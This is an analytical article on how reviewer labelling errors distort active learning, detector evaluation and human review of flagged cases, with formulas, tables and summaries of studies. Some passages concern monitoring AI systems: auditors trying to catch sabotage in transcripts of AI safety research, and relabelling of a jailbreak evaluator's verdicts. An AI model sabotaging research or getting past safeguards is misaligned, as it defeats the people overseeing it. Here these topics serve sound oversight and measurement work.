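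Random errors increase the number of labels both methods need by about the same factor. A reviewer who is right with probability ½ + m has to label about 1/m² similar cases before the majority answer is roughly 98% reliable. For a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, that is about 11 labels, so the active learner needs about 110 and random selection about 11,000, which leaves active learning's hundredfold advantage unchanged.

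Reviewer errors do more damage near the decision boundary. Suppose 10% of conversations are borderline, and reviewers label only 55% of those correctly but make no mistakes on the rest. Finding out which way the borderline conversations lean then takes about 400 borderline labels. An active learner can get these from 400 readings, while random selection needs 4,000. The active learner's advantage falls to ten to one, and a better selection rule can't restore what was lost, because every borderline label is equally unreliable.

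Learning theorists have proved general lower bounds of the same form. If even the best possible classifier disagrees with a share ν of the labels, any active learner can need on the order of ν²/ε² labels to get within ε of that classifier's error rate. Random selection needs about ν/ε², which is 1/ν times as many, however small ε is. With clean labels, by contrast, active learning's advantage in the line example keeps growing as the target gets more precise.

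Uncertainty sampling can even do worse than random selection. In the example, a label on a borderline conversation carries about 1% as much information as a clean one. Uncertainty sampling keeps choosing borderline conversations, while nine in ten of those chosen at random are ones that reviewers label correctly. Random selection therefore produces a better detector if the detector still has a lot to learn from the easier conversations. If reviewers are wrong more often than right on the borderline conversations, each extra reading there makes the detector worse.

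### Experiments with both kinds of error

Experiments largely agree with the theory. *Deep Active Learning with Noisy Oracle in Object Detection* (Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers that find and name objects in pictures. The simulated annotator got 20% of the objects wrong at random, regardless of difficulty, overlooking half of these and misnaming the other half. On the simpler of the two data sets, pictures of handwritten characters, choosing to label the pictures the classifier was least sure about beat random selection throughout.

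Random errors did little damage when labels were plentiful. A classifier trained on all 20,000 training pictures had a mean average precision (a score that combines finding the objects with naming them correctly) of 91.2% with clean labels and 89.4% with the errors. When Schubert and colleagues simulated each kind of error alone, misnamed objects lowered the score more (to 89.2%) than overlooked ones did (to 90.2%). They suspect this is because training uses only a sample of the background, so it often skips an overlooked object but learns from every wrong name.

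Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, studied the opposite situation, in which labellers make more mistakes on cases that the classifier is unsure about. Their labellers had accuracies between 50% and 95%. In the milder of two noise models, the classifier's uncertainty about a case, measured as entropy, is multiplied by one minus the labeller's accuracy, and the label is wrong if the result is at least 0.2. The harsher model uses a more complicated formula with the same cut-off.

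The table gives the F1 scores after ten rounds when the system assigned cases to labellers at random.

| Data set | Milder noise: random selection, uncertainty sampling | Harsher noise: random selection, uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.404, 0.364 | 0.230, 0.205 |
| Radar signals | 0.907, 0.915 | 0.099, 0.108 |
| Sonar | 0.718, 0.706 | 0.302, 0.179 |
| Spam | 0.904, 0.879 | 0.230, 0.143 |
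| Forest cover | 0.396, 0.388 | 0.006, 0.009 |

Random selection did better in seven of the ten comparisons. Many of the margins were small, perhaps partly because the system ended up labelling about 70% of the training data, so the selection rule could make little difference.

The formulas explain why the harsher model was so destructive. On a two-class case that the classifier finds as ambiguous as possible, the milder model gives a wrong label if the labeller's accuracy is below about 71%. Just under half the labellers fall below that threshold, so the labels on such cases are wrong almost half the time. In the harsher model the threshold is about 88%, and five in six labellers fall below it. Most labels on the most ambiguous cases are then wrong, and the classifier learns from them. This is a much more extreme failure than hesitant reviewers would normally produce.

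Ahadi and colleagues also proposed a remedy, a system that gives the most uncertain cases to the most accurate labellers and skips any case where the expected noise is above a limit. It reached an F1 of 0.949 on spam under both noise models. But they set the limit at 0.2, the same threshold the simulation used to make a label wrong, so the system accepted almost only correct labels. The result is better read as an estimate of the gain from avoiding all labelling errors.

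The assumption that people struggle with the same cases as the classifier may also be wrong, because a classifier that has seen only a few examples is unsure about many things that people find obvious. Ahadi and colleagues based one test on 44 online workers, who sorted music clips into genres with an average accuracy of 73%. In that test, uncertainty sampling reached an F1 of 0.671, against 0.650 for random selection. However, the workers had supplied fewer than 10% of the possible labels, and a model fitted to their behaviour filled in the rest.

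Shafir and colleagues looked for clusters of human error in CIFAR-100N, a collection of small photographs, 40.2% of which people had mislabelled. They predicted whether each label was right from whether the labels of the 20 most similar pictures were right, and these predictions were correct 65% of the time. They compare that with 50% for errors spread evenly, but calling every label correct would score 59.8%, so the clustering looks real but modest.

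Their main experiments varied the noise more widely, with 20%, 50% or 80% of labels wrong at random. Their method of picking another case near each suspect label improved accuracy even when a perfect filter had removed every wrong label. On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, a version less likely to return to error-prone neighbourhoods did slightly better.

Shafir and colleagues collected more labels as noise rose, to keep the expected number of correct labels the same, so their experiments can't show how fast noise shrinks the gain from feedback. At 80% noise, the system collected five times as many labels as it would have with no noise, which a company with a fixed number of reviewers can't do.

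### Errors that build up over rounds

A detector that retrains every week keeps its old labels, including the wrong ones. Random errors do no lasting damage, because the share of wrong labels stays the same while the number of right ones grows. Errors are dangerous when they prevent reviewers from discovering them. If reviewers label a new kind of harm as harmless, the retrained detector scores it lower, the selection rule stops sending it for human review, and the wrong labels stay in the training data uncorrected.

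*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) measured a similar process in the rules that security teams use to spot attacks. When a rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst adds an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore, for example, a particular backup program. The study examined 8,234 revisions over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of such rules. Analysts added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 86% ended up narrower than they began.

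About 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Analysts usually review a rule because it has raised an alert, and an exclusion suppresses the alert that might have led someone to reconsider it. Analysts also didn't seem to prioritize the exclusions that mattered most, since an exclusion lasted just as long when no other rule in the collection covered the same attack technique.

This doesn't show that the exclusions were mistakes, and many surely suppressed real nuisances. People also write these rules by hand, while a classifier can be updated when new labels contradict old ones. In Dietz and colleagues' study, weak administrators first harmed the classifier and then, with self-training, gradually improved it. But as false labels from an adversarial administrator accumulated, the system became more confident and sent fewer cases for review. A company that saw its review queue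 shrink this way might wrongly conclude that the detector was improving.

### What accuracy and F1 leave out

Most of these sweeps report accuracy or F1. Dietz and colleagues use a version of F1 that equals accuracy when each case has exactly one label. When targets are rare, accuracy can stay high even after the detector starts missing nearly all of them. F1 can overstate the damage, because some of its drop may come from shifted scores, which engineers could correct by moving the threshold.

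A study with separate error rates and rare positives shows that balanced accuracy has a similar problem. In *Robust Assignment of Labels for Active Learning with Sparse and Noisy Annotations* (2023), Kałuża, Janusz and Ślęzak simulated 15 experts whose true positive and true negative rates averaged 0.8, and gave each a random sample of cases. One data set consisted of credit card payments, fewer than 1% of them fraudulent.

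Kałuża and colleagues tried several ways of combining the experts' labels. On the fraud data, the most accurate method produced labels with a balanced accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.81 for a majority vote. Yet the majority vote produced the best detector, with a balanced accuracy of 0.758. The same reversal occurred on a set of network events with fewer than 6% positives. The researchers have no explanation for it and note that they ran only five repetitions. The score of 0.758 also doesn't show how much fraud the detector would catch at a strict threshold.

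Miller and colleagues avoid this problem, but they studied malware. Their 7-point loss cannot safely be applied to monitors of AI behaviour, where reviewers can be far less accurate and research may ignore reviewer errors entirely. For example, *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) works out which of an AI system's decisions an expert should check, but assumes that the expert is always right.

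In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors had an r of 0.51 and an f of 0.31 at one suspicion threshold, and 0.82 and 0.73 at a lower one. A simulation grid that stopped at f = 0.1 would include neither result. By the break-even formula, labels made at the higher threshold would help at 1% prevalence only if they outnumbered the existing clean labels by more than about 530 to one. Even if half of the transcripts contained sabotage, the ratio would have to exceed about 14 to one.

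## Whether gains at a low false-positive rate can be measured with imperfect labels

Outside a simulation, a company that retrains its detector on reviewer feedback has to measure the gain with labels from reviewers, perhaps the same people whose mistakes went into the training. When the target is rare and the threshold is strict, errors in these labels can make a good detector look terrible, hide most of a real gain, or suggest a gain where there was none.

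### What a labelled random sample shows

Suppose reviewers label a random sample of conversations and engineers treat the labels as the truth. The apparent T is then the share of conversations labelled harmful that the detector flags. Some of these conversations really are harmful, and the detector flags them at the rate T. The others are harmless, and the detector flags them at the rate F. If the reviewer's mistakes and the detector's are conditionally independent,

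apparent T = pT + (1 − p)F,

where p is label purity. In the same way,

apparent F = mT + (1 − m)F,

where m is the share of conversations labelled harmless that are truly harmful:

m = π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

For the careful reviewer at 1% prevalence (r = 0.9, f = 0.05), p is 15.4% and m is 0.106%. The table shows how well three detectors would appear to perform.

| Detector | True T | True F | Apparent T | Apparent F |
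|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 60% | 0.1% | 9.32% | 0.164% |
| After feedback | 70% | 0.1% | 10.85% | 0.174% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 15.38% | 0.106% |

In a million conversations, this reviewer labels 58,500 as harmful, but 49,500 of those are harmless. The detector correctly leaves nearly all of the 49,500 unflagged, and each unflagged one is counted as a miss. A true gain of 10 points is therefore measured as 1.5 points.

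The retrained detector also appears to raise more false alarms, because it catches more of the harmful conversations that the reviewer missed. Even the perfect detector would fail a test that required apparent F to be at most 0.1%. If engineers hold apparent F at 0.1%, correct flags make up 0.064 percentage points of it for a detector that catches 60% of harmful conversations, and 0.074 for one that catches 70%. The better detector therefore has to run at a stricter threshold, which hides part of its advantage.

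Label errors distort the ratio between the two detectors' T much less. Apparent T rises by 16.5% of its old value and true T by 16.7%. When F is tiny, apparent T is almost exactly p times T, and p is the same for both detectors. A team that runs both on the same traffic at the same true F can therefore estimate the relative gain by counting how many of each detector's flags reviewers confirm. To convert that gain into percentage points, the team must also know how much harm both detectors missed.

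### When the reviewer and the detector share mistakes

All of this assumes that the detector and the reviewers make their mistakes independently. A detector trained on reviewers' labels can learn to repeat the reviewers' mistakes, and those shared mistakes then count as successes.

Suppose retraining leaves T at 60% and F at 0.1%, but the detector's 990 false alarms per million conversations now all fall on conversations that the reviewer also wrongly labels harmful. Apparent T rises from 9.3% to 10.9% and apparent F falls from 0.164% to 0.064%, although the true rates have not changed. A true 10-point gain in T would raise apparent T by slightly less.

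In general, dependence adds

(πc₁ + (1 − π)c₀) / (πr + (1 − π)f)

to apparent T. Here c₁ is the covariance between the detector's flags and the reviewer's positive labels among harmful conversations, and c₀ is the same covariance among harmless ones. In the example, c₀ goes from zero to 0.00095. That looks negligible, but harmless conversations are so common that it adds 1.6 points.

Apparent performance can be inflated much more when the detector and the reviewers miss the same conversations. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 harmful conversations are open threats and 3,000 are veiled ones, and reviewers miss every veiled threat but make no other mistakes. A detector that catches 6,000 open threats and no veiled ones has a true T of 60% and an apparent T of 86%. If a new version also catches 1,000 veiled threats, its true T is 70%, but its apparent T stays at 86% and its apparent F doubles from 0.1%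 to 0.2%. A company relying on the apparent figures would reject the better version.

Cormack and Grossman describe the same problem in document search. Random flaws in the reference labels make an excellent system score too low, because no system can reproduce them, while systematic flaws can let a system with similar flaws score well. In *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, Carterette and Soboroff found that large, systematic assessor errors changed average scores little but could change the order of the systems a lot. A company deciding whether to deploy a retrained detector needs that order to be right.

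Using different reviewers for evaluation, as Cormack and Grossman did, removes the mistakes specific to the people who trained the detector. It doesn't help with veiled threats that every reviewer misses.

### The TREC 2009 Legal Track

A search competition in 2009 showed how far wrong labels can distort an estimate of recall. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, by Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, describes how eleven teams searched 569,034 emails from the energy company Enron for material relevant to a mock lawsuit. Each team had to mark every email as relevant or not for each topic it took on.

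The organisers didn't have the resources to label every email. They grouped the emails by which teams had selected them and drew a random sample from each group, including the huge group that no team had selected. Assessors labelled the samples, and the teams could appeal to a senior lawyer, whose decision was final. Grossman and Cormack found many careless errors in these judgments.

The table shows the team with the highest final recall on each of five topics. The figures before appeals come from applying the organisers' sampling weights to the original labels.

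| Topic | Recall before appeals | Recall after appeals | Emails judged relevant in the sample that no team selected: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 4% | 78% | 72, 1 (of 1,856) |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 16% | 67% | 41, 3 (of 2,522) |
| Financial forecasts | 16% | 87% | 10, 0 (of 2,141) |
| Destruction of documents | 14% | 76% | 18, 3 (of 2,658) |
| Football gambling | 72% | 77% | 3, 1 (of 2,484) |

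The appeals changed only the labels, not the searches. On the topic of document destruction, each email in the last column represented about 208 that nobody had read, so the 18 positive labels implied that every team had missed about 3,700 relevant emails. After appeals, the estimate fell to about 620.

Cormack and Grossman argue that ordinary error rates, with r above 0.7 and f far below 1%, explain the jump. The formula for apparent T mostly supports them. At a prevalence of 0.3%, a reviewer with r = 0.7 and f = 0.5% would make a true recall of 80% look like 24%. In the samples of documents that no team had selected, appeals overturned about 0.5% of the labels on financial forecasts and on document destruction. But they overturned 1.5% on the accounting rule and 3.8% on prepaid deals, so f was not far below 1% on those two topics.

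The assessors' misses also affected measured recall. On the document destruction topic, they accepted only 54 of the 240 sampled emails that the best team had selected, while 202 were relevant under the final labels. Correcting only the labels in the group that no team selected would have raised the team's recall from 14% to 41%, and correcting only the other labels would have raised it to 39%. Correcting both raised it to 76%. William Webber and colleagues attributed the change to biased assessors, and so many misses on one topic fit that explanation better than they fit an r above 0.7.

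Another part of the competition had an even more extreme case, in a collection of nearly seven million scanned tobacco-industry documents. The estimated number of documents relevant to one topic rose from about 95 with earlier labels to 26,404 with new ones. Most of the increase came from three documents, each standing for about 8,000 others. Hedin and colleagues read all three and concluded that none was relevant. Because of these three mistakes, each made by a different assessor, no system could score above 0.03 on F1 for that topic.

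However, the corrections depended on which labels the teams chose to appeal, because the organisers treated any label that nobody appealed as correct. Some teams appealed over 90% of the labels that went against them, and others appealed none. Across the 24 entries, the share of these labels that a team appealed correlated at 0.86 with how much its score improved. Hedin and colleagues note that teams that understand the topic well may both search better and appeal better. On one topic where the teams appealed very little, no entry ended above 8% recall, and the organisers considered the results unreliable.

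### Why rechecking only disagreements flatters the detector

The appeals use a common shortcut, rechecking a label only where it conflicts with the detector. This takes little work and finds many wrong labels, but it misses cases where the reviewer and the detector make the same mistake.

Suppose the recheck always finds the truth. Among harmful conversations, the only wrong labels left are on those that both the reviewer and the detector missed. If the two miss independently, their share is (1 − T)(1 − r). Ignoring the few false alarms they share, the measured rate becomes

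T / (1 − (1 − T)(1 − r)).

With T at 60% and r at 0.9, this gives 62.5%, far closer to the truth than the 9% from the uncorrected labels. With r at 0.5, it gives 75%. In the example with veiled threats, rechecking disagreements would leave the first detector's apparent T at 86%, because the reviewer and the detector agree on every veiled threat.

*Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, compares the two biases in a small simulation. Two simulated people labelled 100 documents, each person having an 80% chance of labelling a document correctly, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers then scored two simulated classifiers, one slightly more accurate than the people and one slightly less.

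| Recall measured against | Better classifier | Worse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| The human labels | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| The human labels, with disagreements corrected to the truth | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The uncorrected labels made both classifiers look much worse than they were and hid the difference between them. Correcting the disagreements made the worse classifier look slightly better than it was. When a fallible fourth person made the corrections instead, that classifier's measured recall was 0.80. Differences this small in a single run of 100 documents could be chance, but the direction of the bias is not, because a perfect recheck removes only the errors that counted against the classifier. Measured recall therefore cannot be below the true figure after such a recheck.

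Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran a recheck of this kind on real labels in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They tested whether jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, could get AI models to help with weapons or cyberattacks, and used an automated evaluator to decide which attempts had succeeded. To validate the evaluator, members of their team labelled 600 responses. The evaluator's verdicts differed from 84 of these labels. These differences appeared to be 74 missed successful jailbreaks and 10 false alarms.

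Reviewers relabelled all 84 of the evaluator's apparent errors without seeing the earlier verdicts. They decided that 16 of the 74 apparent misses were not jailbreaks, and that 2 of the 10 apparent false alarms were jailbreaks. With the new labels, the evaluator's miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6%, and its false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3%.

The relabelling was blind, which is good practice, but it left out the 516 responses on which the evaluator and the first label agreed, so the evaluator's measured accuracy could only improve. If 5% of the 330 responses rated unsuccessful by both were in fact successful jailbreaks, the miss rate would return to 28%.

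The recheck also shows how unreliable positive labels are when positives are rare. For GPT-5.5, which was seldom jailbroken, five attempts were labelled as successful jailbreaks in the first round, and the evaluator had missed all five. On the second reading, none of them was a jailbreak, so the evaluator's apparent 100% miss rate came entirely from labelling mistakes.

### Sampling what nobody flagged

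To find cases that both the detector and the reviewer missed, someone has to read a random sample of the cases neither flagged. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) did this for 124,757 GitHub discussions. A language model labelled every discussion as toxic or not. A second classifier then picked out 1,874 whose labels looked doubtful, and two of the researchers reviewed those.

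To find out what this process had missed, they also read 5,000 of the discussions that the second classifier had not picked out. Of the 4,800 that the model had classified as non-toxic, 4 were toxic (0.083%, 95% confidence interval 0.023% to 0.213%), and of the 200 it had classified as toxic, 7 were not. Scaled up, this implies about 129 remaining errors and an overall accuracy of 99.9%.

That accuracy is a poor measure of how many toxic discussions were missed, because fewer than 1% of the discussions are toxic. A miss rate of 0.083% across some 122,000 discussions comes to about 100 missed toxic ones, and the final data set contains 946 labelled toxic. The process therefore missed roughly 10% of the toxic discussions, but the confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22% because the estimate rests on only four toxic discussions found among the 4,800 read.

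The estimate also depends heavily on the reviewers' own f. A reviewer who wrongly called one ordinary discussion in 1,000 toxic would label about five discussions in this sample toxic even if none were. Rahman and colleagues probably did better, since two of them agreed almost perfectly on the first 500. But they knew the model's labels because they were checking them, and knowing the labels can make reviewers more likely to repeat the model's misses.

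A careful team would hide the detector's output and have a second person reread every item in the unflagged sample that was labeled positive, as some participants suggested after TREC 2009 for the documents with the largest weights. In the GitHub study, this would have meant four extra readings. With less accurate reviewers, rereading takes more work and achieves less. In 10,000 unflagged conversations from the running example, about 40 are harmful. The careful reviewer labels 36 of these harmful, along with about 498 harmless ones. A second reader with the same error rates and independent mistakes would confirm about 33 of the harmful ones and 25 of the harmless ones, so the estimated number of harmful conversations would still be almost 50% too high.

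### Correcting for known error rates

If the team knows r and f, it can remove the bias without further reading by using the Rogan–Gladen correction, the one epidemiologists apply to imperfect tests. To estimate T, a team would:

1. Sample the flagged and the unflagged conversations separately, and have reviewers label both samples.
2. Apply the correction to the share labelled harmful in each sample.
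3. Multiply each result by the number of conversations in its group, to estimate how many harmful ones the detector caught and how many it missed.
4. Divide the number caught by the total.

In the running example, reviewers label 5.34% of the unflagged conversations harmful. Subtracting 5% and dividing by 0.85 gives 0.40%, or 4,000 missed harmful conversations in a million. The flagged group gives 6,000 caught, so the estimate of T is 60%, which matches its true value.

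As in the HIV survey, though, a small error in f can make the estimate badly wrong. If f is really 5%, a team that believes it is 4.8% will estimate T at 49%, and one that believes it is 5.2% will estimate 78%. Estimating f to within 0.2 points requires about 46,000 conversations already known to be harmless. Even a team that knew f exactly and sampled 10,000 unflagged conversations would have a standard error of 0.26 points on the 0.40%.

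*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) gives a more general method that, like Rogan–Gladen, needs the labellers' error rates as an input. It estimates recall, precision and the false-alarm rate together, with a range of plausible values for each, and can handle several labellers who disagree or who labelled different cases.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, deal with the case where the judge's error rates are estimates. They want to certify that an AI model fails less often than a limit α, using a large set of labels from an imperfect judge and a small set from people, which they treat as correct. The judge in their experiments is another language model, but the same method works for a fallible reviewer whom a trusted auditor checks.

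If the true failure rate were exactly α, the judge would report failures at the rate q = f + (r − f)α. The model passes only if the reported rate is below q by a safety margin. For a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model at the limit, the margin is

1.645 × √[q(1 − q)/N + α²r(1 − r)/n₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n₀].

N is the number of cases the judge labelled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of true failures and true successes in the small set. The three terms account for chance variation in the judge's sample, the estimate of r and the estimate of f. When failures are rare, α² is close to zero and (1 − α)² is close to one, so the estimate of f again matters far more than the estimate of r.

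Suppose a company wants to certify that less than 0.5% of its unflagged conversations are harmful. The careful reviewer labels 10,000 of them, and an auditor has checked the reviewer on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations. If exactly 0.5% were harmful, the reviewer would label 5.4% harmful. The margin of error is 1.2 points, so the company passes only if the reviewer labels fewer than about 4.2% harmful. But this reviewer labels 5% harmful even when none are, so a company with no harmful conversations would nearly always fail. About 90% of the margin's variance comes from f, and the auditor would have to check about 31,000 harmless conversations to give that company an even chance of passing.

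Feng and colleagues call the performance lost by not knowing the judge's error rates the "Oracle Gap". In their main comparison, which allowed a failure rate of 25% and used 100 human labels, every practical method did worse than a version of their test that was given the exact error rates. They also prove that using the judge beats relying on the small human set alone only if the judge is accurate enough. Their guarantee against certifying a bad model holds in either case, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. A reviewer who does well on the auditor's test cases but worse on unfamiliar kinds of harm would violate that assumption.

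### Estimating error rates without any correct labels

Sometimes nobody can supply correct labels. Su describes work from 1994 on finding volcanoes in radar images of Venus, where no one could check the labels on the ground. The researchers scored each scientist's labels against a best guess they computed from the other scientists' labels.

Latent class models make such estimates from the pattern of agreement between judges. Suppose two reviewers and the detector each judge the same conversations. Their verdicts can form eight patterns, from three positives to three negatives. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns, namely the prevalence and each judge's true and false positive rates. If the judges make their mistakes independently and each is better than guessing, the seven shares determine the seven unknowns. With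 only two judges, there are three independent shares and five unknowns, so many answers fit equally well.

The model's estimates depend on the assumption that the judges make mistakes independently. The model treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it counts shared mistakes as evidence that the judges are right. If both reviewers and the detector miss all veiled threats, the verdicts look almost the same as if veiled threats were harmless, and the model will estimate that the detector catches 86% of the harm. With three judges, the model needs all seven numbers for its estimates, which leaves none for testing the assumption. Adding judges helps only if their mistakes differ from those of the others. Most of the models Su surveys assume independence, although a few allow for some dependence.

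### How many harmless cases a strict threshold needs

Even with perfect labels, showing that F is low takes many cases. If a detector's true F is 0.1%, the chance that it raises no false alarm in n harmless conversations is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about n = 3,000. A team that sees no false alarms in 3,000 harmless conversations can therefore be 95% confident that F is at most 0.1%. When no events occur in n trials, a common shortcut for the 95% upper limit on the event rate is about 3/n.

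Small tests give little evidence about whether a detector meets a strict limit on its false-positive rate (F). The evaluator that Timm and colleagues checked raised no false alarms on 100 responses from Claude Opus 4.7, but the 95% interval for its F still extended to 3.7%. Requiring no false alarms on 3,000 harmless cases is a harsh test, since a detector with a true F of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, would pass only 22% of the time. Estimating an F of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 harmless cases.

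Labelling errors make the test even harder to pass. If the careful reviewer chooses the 3,000 conversations to be labelled harmless, about three of them will actually be harmful. A detector with T = 60% has about an 85% chance of flagging at least one of those, so it will usually fail the test even if it never raises a false alarm.

To measure F, the team can run the detector on a large stream of conversations and review only the ones it flags, because only flagged conversations can be false alarms. In a million conversations, the detector in the running example flags 6,990, of which 990 are harmless. The careful reviewer labels about 1,540 of the flagged conversations harmless, which puts F at 0.156%. This estimate is too high because 600 of the 1,540 are harmful conversations that the reviewer missed. If a second person rereads the 1,540 and the team counts only those that both reviewers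 call harmless, the estimate falls to 0.096%, close to the true value of about 0.1%.

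## When a human check on flagged cases beats a stricter threshold

A company that wants fewer false alarms can raise the detector's threshold or have a person check every flag before anyone acts on it. A stricter threshold misses harmful conversations with middling scores, while a fallible reviewer can reject even those with the highest scores. Which option misses fewer harmful conversations depends on the reviewer's error rates and on how quickly the detector's T falls as the threshold rises.

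### The break-even condition

Suppose the system acts on a conversation only if the detector flags it and a reviewer then labels it harmful. If the two make their mistakes independently, the reviewer confirms a share r of the harmful conversations that the detector flags and a share f of its false alarms. So

final true positive rate = rT, and final false positive rate = fF.

If the threshold stays where it is, adding a reviewer can only lower the share of harm caught. The benefit comes from the drop in false alarms, which lets the company lower the threshold. To end up with a final false positive rate of F, it can run the detector at F/f. Writing T(F) for the detector's true positive rate at a false positive rate of F, review pays when

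r × T(F/f) > T(F).

For example, a detector's scores might be normally distributed for both harmless and harmful conversations, with the same spread and with means 2.5 standard deviations apart. The company wants a final false positive rate of 0.1%. Without a reviewer, the threshold must be 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless mean. That is 0.59 standard deviations above the harmful mean, so the detector catches only 28% of harmful conversations.

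With the careful reviewer from the running example (r = 0.9, f = 0.05), the detector can run at a false-positive rate of 0.1%/0.05 = 2%. At that rate it catches 67% of harmful conversations, and the reviewer confirms nine in ten of them. Together they catch about 60%, more than twice the 28% that the detector catches alone. With a less careful reviewer (r = 0.6, f = 0.2), the detector can run only at 0.5%, where it catches 47%. The reviewer confirms six in ten of those, so the total is 28%, the same as without review.

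The table gives the lowest r at which review pays for this detector, again with a final rate of 0.1%.

| Reviewer's f | Detector's F | Detector's T | Lowest r that pays | Harmless conversations to read per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 89% | 31% | 100,000 |
| 5% | 2% | 67% | 41% | 20,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 57% | 49% | 10,000 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 47% | 59% | 5,000 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 35% | 79% | 2,000 |

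Reviewers can miss many harmful cases and still be useful if they seldom confirm a false alarm. But the auditors who looked for sabotage in AI research transcripts had an r of 0.51 and an f of 0.31. If they checked this detector's flags, the share of harm caught would fall from 28% to 21%.

How much a reviewer helps also depends on the detector. If the means were 4.5 standard deviations apart, the detector alone would catch 92% at F = 0.1%, and adding the careful reviewer would reduce that to 89%. When every flag needs one person's confirmation, the system can catch at most a share r of the harm. Cormack and Grossman's adjudicated strategy partly avoids this limit, because a second person can overrule the first one's rejection. As a detector improves, perhaps through training on reviewers' labels, the same reviewers can go from raising the share of harm caught to lowering it.

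### Reading load and limited capacity

The careful reviewer has to read a lot to achieve this gain. In a stream of a million harmless conversations and 10,000 harmful ones, a detector running at F = 2% flags 20,000 harmless conversations and about 6,700 harmful ones. Reviewing them takes about 445 hours at a minute each. The system catches some 3,300 more harmful conversations than the detector would alone, or one for every eight conversations read. The weaker reviewer reads 5,000 harmless conversations and 4,700 harmful ones for almost no gain. Both calculations assume that r and f stay the same as the queue grows, but fatigue may change them.

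If the team can read only 5,000 conversations and every flag needs confirmation, the detector has to run at about F = 0.17%. The detector and reviewer together then catch 30% of the harm, with a final false positive rate of 0.008%, far below the 0.1% that the company would accept.

The company can use up that allowance by acting automatically on the highest scores and sending the next 5,000 conversations to human reviewers. If it sets the upper threshold at F = 0.084%, the system catches 42% of the harm at a final rate of 0.1%. Even the weaker reviewer becomes useful this way. If the system acts automatically above the F = 0.05% threshold and the reviewer checks conversations between the F = 0.05% and F = 0.3% thresholds, the system catches 33% of the harm instead of 28%, and the reviewer reads fewer than half as many conversations as before.

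This works only if the company is willing to act on some conversations that no person has read. In the first version, it would act automatically on 840 harmless conversations per million. That may be tolerable if the action is to hide a post, but not if it is to call the police.

### Two thresholds with a fallible reviewer

In January 2026, Muric and Minton published a framework for placing two such thresholds. It assumes that the detector's score p is the true probability that a case is positive. Without review, the best guess is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A perfect reviewer removes that risk, so a review is worth most at p = 0.5 and least near 0 and 1. A team that wants the highest accuracy from a fixed budget should therefore review the cases closest to 0.5. For a high F1 score, the team should review a lower band of scores, because the best single cut-off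 for F1 is half the F1 score it achieves.

In their simulations, with scores clustered near 0 and 1, reviewing 20% of cases allowed an F1 of about 0.93, and each further review added less. On scores from their own system for matching duplicate records, they estimated an F1 above 0.985 with under 3% of cases reviewed. They had no correct labels for those records, so they based the estimate on the assumptions that the scores were accurate probabilities and the reviewers made no errors.

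In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) also treat human judgments as correct. Their system decides which aspects of a scientific paper a person should assess and leaves the rest to a language model. It predicted review scores about as well as full human review did, with 20–30% of the human input.

Muric and Minton leave imperfect reviewers to future work, but the extension is short. A reviewer gets a case wrong either by missing a true one, with probability p(1 − r), or by flagging a harmless one, with probability (1 − p)f. Comparing the sum of these with the error from deciding automatically shows that review reduces errors only if p lies between

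f / (r + f) and (1 − f) / [(1 − f) + (1 − r)].

This band runs from 0% to 100% for a perfect reviewer, from 5% to 90% for the careful reviewer, and from 25% to 67% for the one with r = 0.6 and f = 0.2. Cases at p = 0.5 are still the most valuable to review, but each review there prevents (r − f)/2 errors on average instead of 0.5. That is about 0.43 for the careful reviewer and 0.2 for the weaker one.

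In the original framework, extra reviews bring smaller and smaller gains but never make decisions worse. A fallible reviewer does make them worse, on average, for conversations outside the band. If a conversation has a 1% chance of being harmful, leaving it alone is wrong 1% of the time, while sending it to the careful reviewer gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. So a company with spare reviewers should not widen the band until everyone is busy.

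*Majority Voting Versus Learned-Threshold Score Aggregation for Verifying IoT Security Events* examined a system that defers uncertain security alerts from internet-connected devices to human reviewers, and calculated how much their accuracy matters. It measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect verdicts.

| Reviewer accuracy | 12.9% of events deferred | 23.5% of events deferred |
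|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.644 | 0.715 |
| 90% | 0.617 | 0.666 |
| 80% | 0.590 | 0.616 |
| 70% | 0.563 | 0.567 |

With no deferral, the score was 0.542. Deferring more events was well worth the extra work when reviewers were perfect, but when they were right 70% of the time, nearly doubling the workload raised the score by only 0.004. The calculation uses the same reviewer accuracy for every event, so it probably overstates their accuracy on the uncertain ones.

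### Unequal costs and fraud analysts

Counting errors equally suits few real systems. If a false alarm costs λ times as much as a miss, the limits of the review band are easiest to state as odds, p/(1 − p). Review is the cheapest option when the odds lie between

λf/r and λ(1 − f)/(1 − r).

When misses are much worse than false alarms, λ is small and the whole band moves down. The system should then act automatically on cases that are probably harmless and send human reviewers cases that are very probably harmless.

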